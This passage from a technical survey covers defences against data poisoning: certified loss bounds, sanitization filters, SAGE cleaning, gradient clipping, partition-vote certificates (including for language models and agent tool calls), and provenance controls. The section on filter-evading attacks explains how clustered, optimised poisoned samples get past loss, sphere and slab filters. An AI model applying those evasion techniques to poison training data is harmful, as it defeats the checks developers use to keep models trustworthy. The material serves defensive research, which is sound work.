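where P is the set of poisoned samples and θ the model's parameters. Finding the worst P directly is difficult. For a fixed model, however, the worst set just repeats the sample in F with the highest loss, so every θ gives a limit on M:

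M ≤ (1/n) L(θ; D) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y)

The defender looks for the θ that minimizes this limit. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any sample that passes the filter. With ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. Without a filter, if inputs could be arbitrarily large, the second term would be infinite for any model that uses its inputs. A model with all its weights at zero has a loss of 1 on every sample, so the lowest possible limit would be 1.3, which is too high to be useful.

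The search alternates between finding the worst permitted sample for the current model and adjusting the model to it. The samples it finds form an actual attack. If the attacker can't influence the filter, the damage from this attack gets closer to the limit as the dataset grows.

Two assumptions connect this limit to the error on new data: the model does about as well on new data as on the clean training data, and the filter keeps the clean samples that matter to the model.

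Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender a sphere and slab filter based on the true class averages. The task was to tell images of 1s from 7s. The attacker added about 3,900 samples to 13,007 clean images (30 percent of the clean number, or 23 percent of the combined set). No attack they tried raised the error above 4 percent, and the certified limit was 7 percent.

Film reviews were much easier to attack. The learner trained on 25,000 reviews, using counts of 89,527 words to decide whether a review was favourable. Adding 750 poisoned samples, equal to 3 percent of the clean set, raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. Most words have little to do with whether a review is favourable, so the attacker can alter a sample in many ways without making it look unusual to the filter.

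A real defender has to estimate the class averages from data that may be poisoned. With 30 percent poison, the attacker shifted these estimates and rotated the slab, which let through samples far outside the original limits and raised the error on the digits to 40 percent. With 5 percent poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that the digits were safe.

The calculation requires the clean data, so a developer can use it to compare filters on a trusted dataset, but not to certify a model trained on a suspect one.

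### Samples designed to pass the filters

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade filters. They tested the attacks against the sphere, slab, loss, neighbour and SVD filters, one at a time. Each filter discarded 5 percent of each class. The attacker could add samples equal to 3 percent of the number of clean ones, and an attack counted as a success only if it substantially raised the error against all five filters.

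Older attacks failed because their samples stood out. Newer attacks place the poisoned samples close together, so each has near neighbours and passes the neighbour filter. The learner also tends to fit a cluster more closely than a lone sample, which lowers the cluster's loss. Koh and colleagues prove that concentrating the samples barely weakens the attack against a two-class SVM with a fixed filter, provided the permitted region for each class is convex. If fractional copies are allowed, copies of two samples, one from each class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could. Deleting duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

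Clustering the poisoned samples doesn't get them past the sphere and slab filters, because a few samples hardly move the class averages these filters use. The attacker therefore optimises for the most damaging samples, with the filters' limits as constraints.

To get past the loss filter, the attacker chooses a target model that has a high test error but fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then uses only poisoned samples that this target model also fits well. If the attack succeeds, the trained model ends up near the target, so the poisoned samples have a low loss. One version of the attack raised the error on spam to 24 percent with this precaution, compared with only 10 percent without it.

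The table shows the strongest attack on each dataset, against whichever filter limited the damage most:

| Task | Clean samples | Poisoned samples | Error without attack | Error with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 4,137 | 124 | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 25,000 | 750 | 12% | 29% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 54 | 1% | 8% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 390 | 1% | little change |

The digits result agrees with the earlier bound. The film review result is worse for the defender than the earlier 23 percent, but the two experiments used different filters.

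These attackers had the advantage of knowing the clean training set, the test set and the learner. The loss filter prevented much of the damage when the defender used a loss function the attacker didn't expect, or trained in a single pass over the data. The attacks also weren't label-preserving, and Koh and colleagues note that a person might find the labels wrong. Their results therefore show that automatic filters can fail, but not that the same samples would pass human inspection.

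### Cleaning from 22 verified images

A defender may also be able to verify a few samples. A defense that relies on verified samples is useful only if it needs few of them, because a defender with enough verified clean samples could train on those alone. *SAGE* uses 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

Such a small set isn't enough to train a detector. The method therefore trains a network on a different collection, CIFAR-100, so that images of the same class have similar features. It then compares every image in the suspect set with the 22 verified ones and computes

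g = Σᵢ exp(τsᵢ)gᵢ / Σᵢ exp(τsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the suspect image's features and those of verified image i, and gᵢ is 1 if that verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. A larger τ gives more weight to the most similar images. The defender discards the suspect image if g is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and the suspect image's similarity to each of the 20 clean images is 0.5. If its similarity to each of the two poisoned images is 0.8, g is 0.83 and the defender discards it. If that similarity is 0.6, g is 0.27 and the defender keeps it.

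On average, the method found 480 to 500 of the 500 poisoned images when tested against feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. It discarded 769 to 995 images in all, or 1.5 to 2.0 percent of the training set, and 35 to 51 percent of the discarded images were clean. After this filtering, none of the attacks succeeded in more than 5 percent of trials.

These success rates may overstate what the filtering achieved. Meta-Sift, another filter in the comparison, found only 24 of the 500 poisoned images against gradient matching with changes of at most 8 levels, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75 to 20 percent. Accuracy also fell from 94.9 to 89.1 percent, although Meta-Sift had discarded only 2 percent of the images. Something else probably differed between the runs with and without a filter, so the number of poisoned images found is better evidence of how well a filter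 works than the fall in attack success.

The method was less effective elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 30 to 10 percent. For four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from around 90 percent to between 13 and 46 percent. A competing filter, FLARE, reduced the backdoors' success rate to 10 percent or less, but left the model only 46 to 55 percent accurate.

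Finding the two poisoned images may be the hardest part. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of poisoned images with altered inputs and unchanged labels. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, inspectors with that miss rate would need to check about 1,400 images to find two. They would also flag some clean images by mistake, and the method assumes that every verified label is right. An investigation after an incident might find poisoned samples more easily.

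An attacker who knows about the method could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, so that knowing two of them no longer helps a defender find the rest. That would probably weaken the attack too, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Training that limits each sample's influence

Robust training keeps the poisoned samples in the training set and tries to limit their effect. Bagging, one such method, trains many models on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions by vote. If each model trains on 1,000 of 50,000 images and ten are poisoned, about 82 percent of the models train on no poisoned images. If 500 are poisoned, practically every model trains on some, and they still make up an average of 1 percent of each subset. Bagging therefore relies on the attacker having few samples. Laishram and Phoha also object to the computation needed to train and run 3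 to 50 classifiers.

Augmentation changes the images at random during training. Ordinary crops and flips usually improve clean accuracy, and they nearly eliminated one backdoor in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests. Mixup, a stronger form, blends pairs of images and their labels, so an equal blend reduces an attacker's change of 8 levels to 4. These defenses rely on the poison depending on exact pixel values. An attacker can counter them by copying a trigger into all four corners, as Turner and colleagues did, or by applying the same random changes while computing the poison, as Geiping and colleagues did.

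Adversarial training reduces accuracy more. A network adversarially trained on Fowl and colleagues' fully altered training set was more than 11 percentage points less accurate than one trained normally on clean images.

A learner can also shorten any gradient that exceeds a chosen length c:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

where g is now the gradient of one sample's loss. With c = 1 and batches of 100, no sample can contribute more than 0.01 to the length of the average gradient. Without the limit, a sample whose gradient has a length of 50 would contribute up to 0.5. Clipping therefore helps against a few extreme samples. It should do less against gradient matching, which relies on many samples with gradients that point in a similar direction. It also slows learning from rare but genuine samples if the model still gets them badly wrong.

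If the learner adds enough random noise to the clipped gradients, training becomes differentially private, which means that adding one sample can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a limited factor. Suppose that factor is 1.1 and a model misclassifies a certain input in 1 percent of training runs. Ten poisoned samples can raise this to at most 2.6 percent. For 50 samples, the calculated limit exceeds 100 percent and therefore guarantees nothing. A smaller factor requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the guarantees from differential privacy as statistical and limited to certain settings.

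*Provable stability defenses for targeted data poisoning* (Vijitbenjaronk, 2020) bases a guarantee on algorithmic stability, which means that changing one training sample has little effect on the model. If one sample can move an input's score by at most 0.02, and the score is 0.6 from the decision boundary, then 29 samples can't change the label. Stability often comes from stronger regularisation, the penalty on large parameters. But Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made their attacks more damaging under the sphere filter, because it made it harder to fit both the clean and the poisoned samples. Limiting each sample's influence doesn't rule out large combined damage from poisoning 3 percent of them.

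EPIC, another method tested in *SAGE*, drops samples during training if their gradients are isolated from the rest. Against gradient matching, it discarded about 40 percent of the training set but removed fewer than 60 of the 500 poisoned images. Random deletion at that rate would have removed about 200. The model's accuracy was about 88 percent, two points lower than after cleaning with the 22 verified images.

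### A vote among separate models

Blum and colleagues' voting method protects a prediction by training models on separate blocks of data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the same idea into a certificate for individual predictions by neural networks:

1. The defender assigns every training sample to one of k partitions by a fixed rule that depends only on the sample itself. For images, the rule can be the sum of the pixel values, divided by k, with the remainder giving the partition.
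2. The defender trains one model on each partition, with a fixed random seed and the samples in a fixed order.
3. All k models classify each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

An added sample enters only one partition, so it can change at most one model's vote. Suppose 50 models split 35 to 15. In the worst case, an attacker who adds nine samples puts each in a different partition and changes nine votes, which makes the split 26 to 24 and leaves the prediction the same. A tenth sample could produce a tie, which the defender settles by a fixed rule.

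In general, the prediction c is safe against

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + t_c′))/2⌋

additions or deletions. Here n_c is the number of votes for c, the brackets mean rounding down, and t_c′ is 1 if class c′ would win a tie with c and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different partition. A certificate for nine changes therefore covers nine added samples but only four altered ones.

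The proof makes no assumption about what the poisoned samples look like. They can have correct or incorrect labels, and the attacker can know the partition rule and every other detail of training. The attacker can defeat the guarantee only by supplying more samples than it covers. The certificate also applies to inputs with a backdoor trigger, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this helps only if the trigger wouldn't fool an unpoisoned model. The same paper contrasts the method with bagging, whose random subsets can overlap and whose guarantees are probabilistic.

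On CIFAR-10, with 50 partitions of about 1,000 images each, half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified against nine additions or deletions (0.018 percent of the training set). The vote classified 70.2 percent of test images correctly, and the average single model 56.4 percent. A ResNet-18 trained on the whole set reaches about 95 percent, although Levine and Feizi used a different network.

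With more partitions, an attacker has to change more votes, but each model has less data to learn from. With 250 partitions, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 55.7 percent, and the certificate for half of the images covered only five changes. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples, so with 3,000 partitions of 20 images each, the vote was still right 93.4 percent of the time, and the certificate covered 509 changes.

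Guarantees against false labels can be larger. If the defender can trust the images, every model can learn its features from all of them and needs labels only from its own partition. For CIFAR-10, the certificate then covered 392 label flips, with an accuracy of 89.0 percent. This guarantee doesn't cover label-preserving attacks, because they alter the images. Levine and Feizi also describe an earlier method that trains models on noisy copies of the data and can certify against altered images with unchanged labels. For 13,007 digits, the largest distortion it could certify was 2 pixels over the entire training set.

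### What certificates reach now

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition voting by using each sample to train several models, assigned in a fixed pattern. Further changes of this kind may not improve certificates much. According to the lethal dose conjecture, if classifying an input correctly requires n clean samples, no learner trained on N samples can withstand more than on the order of N/n poisoned ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that, if this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so better certificates would have to come mainly from learners that need less data.

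Recent work tries to drop the assumption that one sample can make a model vote for anything. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies the training process against an attacker who knows everything about it, including the starting weights. A defender might combine this with voting. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines how many false labels it takes to change each model's vote. If the individual models are robust, a few partitions can give a stronger guarantee than many. So far this method works only for label flipping and sufficiently wide networks.

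Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied partition voting to language models, with each model voting on the next token. They distinguish stability (no token changes) from validity (the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output). Suppose 50 models cast 25 votes for one harmless token, 20 for another and 5 for a harmful one. Changing three votes can replace the first token with the second. To make the harmful token win, the attacker has to bring it at least level with both of the others, which takes at least 12 changed votes. Certificates for validity can therefore be much larger than those for stability.

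Ghitu and Wicker certified an AI agent's tool calls against changes to as much as 0.5 percent of the dataset, which would be 50 examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000. Their method has a collection of models vote on the output. In ordinary tests against backdoors, voting lowered the attack success rate from 40–48 percent to below 6 percent. Generation is slow because the whole collection has to vote, which they call an open problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes generation faster but weakens the guarantee.

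The training sets in these experiments are small compared with the text used for pre-training. A vote among k models can withstand at most k/2 added samples. To certify against the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need at least 500 language models, each pre-trained on a different 1/500 of the text. The developer would also have to run all of them to produce each token, and the guarantee would cover only outputs on which nearly all the models agreed.

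### Records and access control

Before training, developers can also control who may add data and record where each sample came from. A provenance record might contain the contributor, the time of collection and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For image datasets that list web addresses, developers can use hashes to detect pictures that somebody has replaced since the dataset was compiled, for instance after buying an expired domain. Hashes don't help if a picture was already poisoned when its hash was recorded.

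Knowing when samples were collected can help a filter detect poisoning. Koh and colleagues cite a 2008 method that assumes an attack appears only in short periods of a long collection. An attacker who knows this can spread the poisoned samples over the whole collection, though that takes patience and continued access.

Developers can control access by requiring accounts, limiting how much each contributor supplies, or holding new data for review. With a limit of ten documents per website, an attacker who wants to place 250 needs at least 25 sites. But Graf and colleagues found that visitors' comments on other people's pages can reach training data, so developers who record only the website would blame its owner and miss the attacker. Strict limits also exclude honest contributors, and developers need their data.

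Reliable records of who contributed each sample could strengthen partition voting. If the defender assigned partitions by contributor instead of by sample, each contributor could change at most one vote, however many samples they sent. In the vote of 35 to 15, nine dishonest contributors couldn't overturn the result. This only works if access control prevents attackers from easily posing as many different contributors. Records also make recovery easier, because a developer who discovers one poisoned sample can find and delete everything from the same source, then train again.
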